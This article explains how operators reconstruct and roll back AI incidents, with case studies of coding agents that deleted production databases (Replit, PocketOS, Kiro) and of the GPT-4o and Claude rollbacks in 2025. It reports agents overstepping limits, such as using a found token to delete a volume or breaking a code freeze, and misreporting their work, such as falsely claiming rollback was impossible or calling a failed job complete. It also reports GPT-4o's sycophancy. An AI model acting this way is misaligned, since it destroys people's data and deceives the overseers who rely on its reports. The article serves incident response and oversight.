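# Monitoring and rollback failure in AI systems: reconstructing incidents fast enough to contain harm

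## Why reconstruction time matters in an AI incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health or rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies this definition to AI systems that act on their own. Once an incident has begun, the people who run the system have to notice it, work out what the system did, stop it and repair the effects. The first two steps depend on monitoring, which means watching the system and keeping records of what it does. Much of the repair consists of rollback, which returns the system to an earlier recorded state.

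Reconstruction, or working out what happened in an incident, often takes longer than the damage itself. A program can delete a database in seconds, but responders may then spend days finding out which program did it, what else it touched and whether it is still running. Until they know, they risk stopping the wrong program or restoring data that the same fault will damage again.

### What an agent does and what it leaves behind

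An agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps with little or no human direction. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program gives it the task and the history so far, checks its reply for any request to use a tool, runs the tool, and adds the result to the history before calling the model again. Each request, such as one to run a command or write to a database, is a tool call.

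*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an incident with an older AI system may involve only one input and one output, whereas an agent's incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and changes to the agent's surroundings. An investigator then has to explain the whole sequence. Such an incident doesn't require an attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes how an agent can use the user's own access rights to turn a vague request into an irreversible series of actions that the user never intended.

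A run of this kind normally leaves traces in several places. The program around the model keeps an application log, which is a timestamped list of events such as starts, connections and errors. An investigator can use this log to learn when the program was working and where it failed, but usually can't learn much from it about the content of the work.

The transcript stores the content of one agent run, with its inputs, tool calls and results, and the model's reasoning where the program keeps it. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what an investigator could recover from the disk of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that can send email, control a browser and change files. They found that the transcript was the richest single source. It records each tool call with its arguments and an identifier that also appears on the result,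 so an investigator can match what the agent tried with what came back. OpenClaw's application log also marks the start and end of each call. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. This check is only possible for a short time, because OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours.

Even a complete transcript does not fully explain why an agent acted as it did. Gruber and Hilgert note that the companies behind the leading models often return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and that OpenClaw does not store the exact text assembled for the model at each step. The agent's own account can also be wrong. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells a case from July 2025 in which a user asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as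 if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a place that did not exist, which destroyed them. It then found the old folder empty and reported that stage of the job complete.

Records kept outside the agent are a check on this. A cloud audit log is a cloud provider's list of requests to create, change or delete rented servers and storage, with the time and credential used for each. It can show that a deletion took place and which key authorised it, but not who was using the key. If an agent works with an employee's credentials, its entries may look the same as the employee's. Ezell and colleagues give a similar example from web browsing, where snapshots of an agent's session may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data-collection terms on an earlier visit.

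Database logs record, in order, the commands a database received or the changes it made, depending on how the operators set them up. They are the best evidence of which data changed, but a mistaken refund leaves the same kind of entry as a correct one, and the entry does not identify the instruction the agent was following. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry group's publication, recommends that investigators use database and web-server logs alongside the AI system's own records, and that operators attach a shared identifier to activity so that investigators can join entries from different systems.

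Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs are not necessarily sufficient evidence. Under their criteria for comparing logging methods, for example, a log that identifies the agent but omits its permissions leaves open whether the agent was allowed to act. Engineers who want to prevent such gaps build an event journal, an ordered, append-only record complete enough to reconstruct the sequence of actions.

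### The vocabulary of response

The examples below all concern an invented agent that handles refunds for an online shop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Working out from records what a system did, in what order, under whose authority and with what effects | From the transcript and the payment records, staff establish that the agent refunded 212 orders twice after a manager's ambiguous request. |
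| Containment | Stopping further harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause | Staff cancel the agent's access to the payment service while the double refunds still puzzle them. |
| Checkpoint | A saved state to which a rollback can return | The shop copies its order database every night at two o'clock. |
| Rollback | Returning a system, its data or a model to an earlier recorded state | Staff restore last night's copy of the database, and the morning's genuine orders vanish along with the false entries. |
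| Compensating action | A new action that offsets an effect which nobody can erase | The shop bills the 212 customers for the second refund. |
| Blast radius | Everything that an agent or a fault can reach and damage | The agent's password also opens the payroll database, so payroll is within the blast radius even though the agent never touched it. |

A rollback reaches only what the checkpoint covers. An email that the wrong person has read, to take Vanlightly's example, stays read.

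### From the first harmful action to containment

The time between an agent's first harmful action and containment has four parts. Detection lasts until someone notices a problem or an alarm goes off. During triage, someone checks that the report is real and judges how urgent it is. During scoping, responders establish which agents, accounts and data are involved. Stopping is the time it takes to carry out the decision to contain the incident, for instance by cancelling credentials or shutting down a server.

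*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current federal guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes judging an incident's magnitude as often one of the hardest parts of a response. A superficial search can miss other affected systems, where the incident then continues unnoticed.

If an agent damages *r* items per unit of time, and *B* is the number of items within its blast radius, the damage *D* at containment is roughly

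$$D = \min\bigl(B,\; r \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{triage}} + t_{\text{scope}} + t_{\text{stop}})\bigr)$$

The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

| | Fast agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Deletes customer records | Enters wrong amounts in customer accounts |
| Rate | 20 per second | 40 per day |
| Items within reach | 12,000 | 500,000 |
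| Detection | 5 minutes | 30 days |
| Triage | 10 minutes | 1 day |
| Scoping | 30 minutes | 4 days |
| Stopping | 5 minutes | 1 day |
| Total time | 50 minutes | 36 days |
| Damage | 12,000 records, all within reach | 1,440 entries |

The fast agent runs out of records after ten minutes, while the staff are still in triage, so quicker scoping or stopping would not save any records. An automatic limit that halted the agent after ten seconds would keep the loss to 200 records, as would a password that gave access to only 200. With the slow agent, detection takes up five-sixths of the time. Halving detection time would prevent 600 wrong entries, compared with 40 for making the final stop instantaneous.

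The formula assumes a steady rate and treats every item as equally valuable. It also stops counting harm at containment, so it understates the harm from slow investigations. A shop that has lost its database stays closed until someone restores it. Wrong amounts can spread into invoices and reports, and people act on them, long after the agent has stopped. Nobody can correct those entries until they know which ones are wrong, so a slow reconstruction adds to the harm even when containment was quick.

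Late detection also makes reconstruction harder, because records expire. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day rule, the record of the slow agent's first wrong entry would be due for deletion on the day somebody noticed the problem. The EU's AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even that period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up in small steps.

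### Stopping a system and understanding it

An operator can cancel an agent's credentials without any idea why it misbehaved. The incident workflow that Microsoft publishes for agents puts the steps in that order: triage within 15 minutes, then containment within an hour for the gravest incidents, with a kill switch if need be, and only afterwards the audit logs and the search for a root cause. (The fast agent in the illustration would have finished before the 15 minutes were up.)

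Operators need some understanding of an incident before they can contain it, because they can't stop a process they haven't found. OpenClaw, for example, can start helper agents and run tasks on a schedule. An operator who closes the conversation where the problem appeared may leave behind a scheduled task that will run again that night.

The most common mistake in incident response, according to Portland State University's *Incident Response*, is destroying evidence in the rush to stop the damage. Switching off a machine, for example, wipes its working memory, including the list of running programs and open connections. For a model with a stored memory, the Coalition for Secure AI lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history as possible containment measures. Because both may hold evidence, it advises operators to make forensic copies first. Running the agent again cannot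 replace those copies, because a model generally will not produce the same output twice, even from the same input.

Stopping can also interrupt useful work. An agent that halts between charging a customer and recording the order creates a new error. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since replaced by the 2025 guidance, lists service availability and the preservation of evidence among the criteria for choosing how to contain an incident. It also describes how containment can cause damage when a malicious program periodically checks that it can reach another machine and overwrites the disk after a responder cuts the connection.

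Harm continues while responders delay containment. Both NIST guides call deliberate delay dangerous, because an intruder may use the time to gain further access or reach other systems. The 2012 guide nevertheless favours taking an early snapshot of the affected system, before responders accidentally alter anything. Whether to copy evidence before containment depends largely on the rate of harm. In the illustration, the slow agent would make about two more wrong entries during an hour of copying, which is acceptable for the sake of the evidence, but the fast agent would affect another 1,200 records in a single minute.

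### Why reconstruction is slow

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, observes that established response plans assume software behaves the same way every time and leaves evidence in familiar places such as system logs and disk images. Neither assumption holds for AI agents. Six problems with the records recur, often several at once, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide a test of this list.

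- Records are missing: without logs of prompts and tool calls, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns, it can be hard to prove what happened.
- They are scattered: *Auditable Agents* describes deployments in which *Auditable Agents* (2026)

 places several vendors, each holding only part of the trace.
- They are unordered: clocks on different machines disagree, Pustozerova and colleagues note, so timestamps may not settle which action came first.
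- They are too large: NIST expects software to filter the mass of events before a person looks at any of them.
- They are untrustworthy: an agent's own report can be wrong, and Li and colleagues add that text planted by an attacker can distort the logs.
- The wrong people read them: whoever sees the warning may lack the knowledge to recognise it or the authority to stop the system.

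## Coding agents that deleted production databases: Replit and PocketOS

A production database holds the live data a business runs on, rather than the test data its developers use. In July 2025, and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted one without being asked to. The loss was obvious in both cases, but the owners didn't know whether a usable copy still existed. In the second case, it took about two days to find out.

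### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a website where people build software by telling an agent what they want, which its users call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor in subscription-software companies, had spent nine days using it to build an app for his business community, SaaStr, when the agent deleted the app's database. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

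Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and by SaaStr's count he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The freeze consisted only of those instructions. Replit had no setting to enforce it, so the agent could still change both the code and the data. The test and live versions of the app also shared one database, though SaaStr had assumed they were separate. An agent allowed to work on the test data could therefore delete the live data too.

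The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work". Soto (2025) had already described the feature two months earlier in *Replit App History*, written for Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases. Users could return both an app's code and its data to any checkpoint. According to the technology publication The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide also listed database changes as reversible by a rollback.

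SaaStr writes that the agent "lied" (its quotation marks). Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known the options. Not knowing the options would be enough to explain the answer, since SaaStr lists the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback among the causes. Either way, SaaStr says the claim nearly prevented the recovery.

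Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin did it manually, while an extract from the magazine Fast Company, reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. A later article in The Stack says the recovery took a couple of hours, but it cites unnamed reports, so the figure is poorly supported.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes within days. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, and restricted the agent to the development database by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the separation as a beta feature. Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation so that the agent could suggest a rollback, and promised a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss the work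 but not change anything. SaaStr objected that this still doesn't enforce a code freeze. In October 2025, Replit's head of developer relations announced that deleted databases would remain recoverable for seven days, at first by request to support staff (Palmer, 2025).

A later change made recovery somewhat harder to understand. By 2026, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback did not affect the database by default. Users had to select an option to include the development database and restore the production database through a separate procedure. This protected genuine entries made since the last checkpoint, but a user in Lemkin's position had to know about two procedures instead of one.

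### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database. The main source is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post that PocketOS's founder, Crane, published on X the next day.

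By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. It found that some login details did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of rented disk storage. To do that it needed an API token, a string that a program uses in place of a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and says he did not know it also gave permission to delete data.

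The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API to delete a volume. Railway's system accepted the token as valid and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the production database and the backups, and the newest copy Crane could still use was three months old. He says all this took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild three months of bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. His newest customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

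Crane wrote his post 30 hours after the deletion. PocketOS was running again by then, with large gaps in its data, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. The 30 hours is therefore not the length of the outage, as press reports often state, or of the recovery.

### How the data came back

Railway did recover the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates Crane's announcement to Sunday, 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces the post with the date of 27 April. Time zones could explain the difference. Cooper told Leib that his team had restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane gave the same figure. For about two days before that, nobody who could restore the data had done so. Neither man's statement explains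 the delay. Crane's post is inconsistent about whether Cooper responded, since Crane quotes an early reply from Cooper but later complains that Cooper had not personally responded in public.

Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gave the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups. The agent had used an old API route where deleting a volume also deleted the records linked to it, which made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" on screen.

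This conflicts with Crane's statement that the backups were gone. Railway's documentation supports Crane, since a copy from February 2026 already included a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab also says that Railway now delays deleting backups, which suggests that the old route deleted them rather than just hiding them. Cooper mentions both the customer's backups and the disaster backups, but neither he nor Abdelwahab specifies which copy Railway used. Which copy it was made no practical difference to Crane, because he could reach neither without Railway's help.

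Abdelwahab defends the API by saying that it handled a valid request as it always had. He concedes that the token gave access to the whole account and that Railway's set-up page did not make the choice between it and narrower tokens obvious. Railway did offer tokens restricted to one project or one environment, although Crane had claimed it offered no such limits, and a token for staging alone should have kept the agent out of production. But Crane thought he had a command-line token that allowed domain changes and forbade deletions, and Abdelwahab doesn't list one of that kind.

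Crane says the guardrails Cursor advertised against destructive commands failed in April. He also points to a bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025, in a mode meant to keep the agent from making changes. Nobody from Cursor has confirmed or disputed his account of the guardrails. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company.

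Much of the story therefore has only one witness.

| Crane's account | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| The agent was on a staging task and met a credential mismatch | None |
| The token lay in an unrelated file and was meant for domain changes | Abdelwahab confirms that it was on the user's machine and covered the whole account, but not its purpose |
| One request deleted the volume at once | Abdelwahab confirms it |
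| The deletion took nine seconds | None |
| The backups went with the data | Railway's documentation supports it; Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable |
| Rental firms lost three months of bookings for the weekend | None |
| Railway later restored the data | Cooper and Abdelwahab confirm it |

Abdelwahab repeats that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. He presumably took this from Crane, since Railway's servers would have received only the request and the token.

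Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. Information Age reports that he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." He may not have intended to give it access, but the agent could read the file and the token was valid, so it could have damaged production all along.

### Backups that share the fate of the data

A checkpoint is useful only if it survives the event that makes a rollback necessary. The probability of losing both the data and its copy is

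$$P(\text{both lost}) = P(\text{data lost}) \times P(\text{copy lost} \mid \text{data lost})$$

Backups stored on the same volume as the data provide no protection if someone deletes that volume, but they work well if a faulty program overwrites some rows in a table. Bad edits are an ordinary reason for restoring a database, so Crane goes too far in saying that such backups protect against no failure that matters. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to its most common type of database, correctly states that the backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume.

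A few weeks later, another Railway customer lost production tables containing bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. The customer, docrocket-mad, had no backups and asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received, in a forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. According to the reply that the forum marks as the solution, Railway has safeguards for the loss of a volume, which is what happened to PocketOS, but it could not reverse a valid database command when the volume was intact. The customer was left to attempt a recovery from the database's own log of changes.

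Railway's safeguards against the loss of a volume therefore gave this customer no usable checkpoint, and a backup that disappears with its volume doesn't give a company in PocketOS's position one either. Storing a copy at another site isn't enough. Railway's guide recommends exporting the database on a schedule to a separate storage area, but its worked example creates that area in the customer's own Railway project. An account-wide token like the one Crane's agent found gives access to everything in the account, presumably including the exported copies. A copy is safe from an agent only if no credential the agent can find can delete it.

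The guide also advises operators to rehearse a restore and record how long it took and how old the copy was. Crane's usable backup was three months old. A rehearsal also shows operators what copies they have. Lemkin had a working checkpoint but for a while believed the agent's claim that he didn't. Crane's data was still in Railway's storage while his customers searched their email for bookings.

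### Why an alert would not have saved the data

Monitoring limits damage only if somebody can act on a warning before the harm is complete. Crane noticed the deletion quickly, but it had finished long before he reached Railway's executives. A faster alarm would not have helped, because a single request did all the harm and there was no further request to block once Railway had accepted it. Most destructive commands leave a person slightly more time to intervene, but not much. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the agent deleted files at a steady pace, a person who took one minute to read an alert and stop it would have lost more than half of them.

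Operators can get that time back by delaying the deletion itself. Railway's website already did this before April, keeping deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but its API did not. Railway added the delay to the API after the incident, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) cites the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. The agent can still send its request instantly, but operators now have two days to notice it, work out what it was and cancel it.

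The new two-day delay is short for a small company, because a deletion on Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, before anyone who works office hours returns to work. Replit's seven days would cover a weekend. Neither delay applies to a command run inside the database, like the one that destroyed the other customer's tables. Crane wants a stricter barrier, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person.

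### The agent's "confession" as evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It added, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane presents this as an admission "on the record, in writing", and some of the press put it in headlines.

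The agent's confession is much weaker evidence than a human's would be. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, an AI system generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, and models also tend to tell users what they want to hear. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* makes the same point more bluntly. The model would have received Crane's question at the end of the session's history, and it generated a reply that fit that history rather than looking up a stored memory of its motives. The history by then included a disastrous deletion and Crane's demand for an explanation, so an apology was the likely reply whatever had caused the deletion.

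Parts of the confession may still be true, and an investigator with the right records could check several of them. The transcript would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. Railway's configuration would show which environments used the volume. The agent's stated guess about staging is harder to check. It would be well supported if the program had saved the model's reasoning from before the request and that reasoning mentioned staging. Otherwise, the only evidence is what the model wrote afterwards. Crane's post reproduces the command and the confession but not the steps between them.

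The confession also claims more than the rules it quotes. One of them forbids destructive commands in git, the program that developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a volume through a hosting company's API is not a git command. The agent nevertheless treats the rule as one it had broken, and Crane concludes that it broke every rule it had. The other rule it quotes, an order never to guess, fits better. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to prevent a repetition, because a rule that the agent ignored calls for a different remedy from a rule that did not cover the case. (Crane's own remedy, which is to enforce limits in the API and the tokens instead of in written instructions, would work for both.)

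Replit's agent also produced a confession. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes its statement that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and panicked. SaaStr's account of the causes also describes the agent as panicking, in quotation marks, after database queries returned nothing. But the agent had also claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin could test that claim by trying a rollback, and it was wrong. He had no comparable way to test the claim that it had panicked. Since the agent was wrong about something so easy to check, its account of its own state of mind deserves no extra trust.

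### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Even less evidence is public about Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon. The Financial Times reported that Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's account of that report, the agent decided to delete and recreate the system it was working on. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", in a reply quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, and said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence,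 since any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The two explanations are largely compatible: loose permissions would have made the deletion possible, and the agent, if the sources are right, chose to do it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, which addresses the permissions. Whether there was a second incident is also disputed. Amazon calls the claim that one affected AWS "entirely false", although The Decoder quotes it as saying that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service. AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage but never released it.

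## Withdrawing a faulty model: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

Sometimes the model itself needs to be rolled back. Most people use a model that runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can replace it for everyone at once and can restore the earlier version if it has kept it. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. Anthropic faced a harder problem that August, when answers from its Claude models got worse although the models themselves had not changed.

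### How an update made GPT-4o too agreeable

OpenAI updates GPT-4o by testing many small changes to its training separately and combining them into one new model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. The result was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

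In reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour an agreeable answer, and in what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed only too much attention to short-term feedback.

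Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update and the company compared their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so a model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups had an advantage. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.

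Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new model before release, felt that this one was slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly flagged. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
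|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and, late that night, changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The old version is back for all free users, with paying users to follow |

The last entry comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI could rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, without changing the model. It says that doing so quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

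Detecting the problem took about three of the five days, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had less reason to connect a strange answer with a new version.

OpenAI didn't have to know which of the combined changes was at fault, because restoring the old model removed all of them, including the useful ones. OpenAI describes the restored model only as the previous version, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives its version number, which dates it to November 2024, five months before the update.

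OpenAI promised afterwards to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so no public rollback was needed. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* confirms the decision.

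### Three faults in the systems that serve Claude

Claude is a family of models that includes Sonnet, Opus and Haiku. Anthropic runs them on three kinds of chip and also offers them through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, traced weeks of complaints to three separate faults in this infrastructure.

| Fault | Start | Requests affected | Fix or rollback | End |
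|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Corrected routing, from 4 September | 16 September on Anthropic's own services and Google's; Amazon's still in progress on 17 September |
| A wrong setting produced stray characters and broken code | 25 August | No figure given | Rollback on 2 September | 28 August for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
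| A compiler fault disrupted the choice of words | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | No figure given; confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback, one model at a time | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3; no date for Sonnet 4 |

The compiler fault shows how a repair can expose an older problem. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and then picking one of the likelier ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the likeliest token, because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut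 for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together.

### Why the reports contradicted each other

Users' reports varied because the incident affected them differently. One might see Thai characters in an English answer, another might get poor answers because a request was misrouted, and a third might notice nothing. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so the bad answers were concentrated among some users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident.

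The timing was also misleading. Willison, who blogs about AI models, quotes an early notice in which Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had deteriorated for 56.5 hours, ending on 28 August, and that it had rolled back the software change responsible. The dates match the second fault, which affected Sonnet 4 for another five days. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong machines. Complaints jumped that day, but the routing fault was already 24 days old. An engineer looking for a new fault on 29 August would have found only an ordinary adjustment, and Anthropic says it did not immediately connect the complaints to that change.

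Anthropic's diagnosis changed over several public notices. On 9 September, the company listed two faults as resolved in *Model output quality* (2025) and said it was still watching reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added that the second fault had also affected Opus 3. It then announced that it had found the root causes and put mitigations in place for each.

### Why tests and privacy rules slowed the diagnosis

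Anthropic says its evaluations, the standard tests it runs on its models, missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They were also noisy, meaning that scores varied by chance. A fault that affects few requests barely moves an average. If a share *s* of requests goes wrong and accuracy on those requests falls by *d*, overall accuracy falls by

$$\Delta = s \times d$$

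Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80% of test questions correctly when requests are routed properly and 70% when they are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.08 percentage points. To distinguish that drop from chance by the rough standard of two standard errors, engineers would need to compare two runs of about two million questions each. At the peak share of 16%, about 5,000 questions per run would be enough. Even a very large test would miss the fault if it ran on servers that received no misrouted requests. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

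Engineers usually investigate a bad answer by finding the request that produced it and trying it again. Anthropic's privacy controls restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These controls protected users but kept engineers from examples that could have helped them identify or reproduce the faults. Under the 30-day default retention that Ezell and colleagues describe, conversations from 5 August would also have been due for deletion on 4 September, the day Anthropic began fixing the routing.

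Reading a conversation would not always have been enough to diagnose a fault. The compiler fault came and went depending on which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. For the routing fault, engineers might have learned a good deal without reading anything private, by comparing the rate of thumbs-down clicks on the two kinds of server.

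Voluntary user feedback partly gets around the privacy problem. The team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relied on it in October 2025 after complaints that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. This method depends on users noticing the problem, which is easier when a sentence switches to Korean than when the model's reasoning gets slightly worse.

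### Knowing what to roll back

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in about a day because all the suspect changes had arrived in one package, and the previous package still worked. Anthropic had no equivalent version of Claude to restore. Claude's faults were in routing, settings and compiled code, and they had begun on different dates and affected different models. Rolling back one change could improve some answers while others stayed bad, which made it hard to tell whether the rollback had worked. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change as a precaution.

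The Codex team found several small causes rather than one large one. They included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a fault that caused the sudden changes of language in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. To narrow the search, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a change on or off without a new release. This left fewer combinations of flags to check, which matters because a fault that appears only when two particular flags are on can be missed when each is tested alone.

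### What a restored model leaves behind

Rolling back a model changes only its future answers. Someone who left a job that weekend in April because ChatGPT encouraged it would still be out of work after the rollback. Faulty code that Claude wrote in August also stays in a customer's program until somebody finds it. OpenAI knew when the sycophantic version was in use, but neither of its accounts mentions contacting people who had received bad advice.

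A fault can also pass into later models, because developers train new models partly on text written by older ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. In November 2025 the company noticed that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Staff found the cause only months later. A reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

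OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, and a search of that model's training data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The habit appeared again, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. Staff could search for these words, but no particular word marks excessive agreement, so it would be much harder to find in a later model's training data.

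### A similar failure in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published another account of declining quality, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It again describes three overlapping changes that together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and Anthropic had not become clearly faster at diagnosing the problem.

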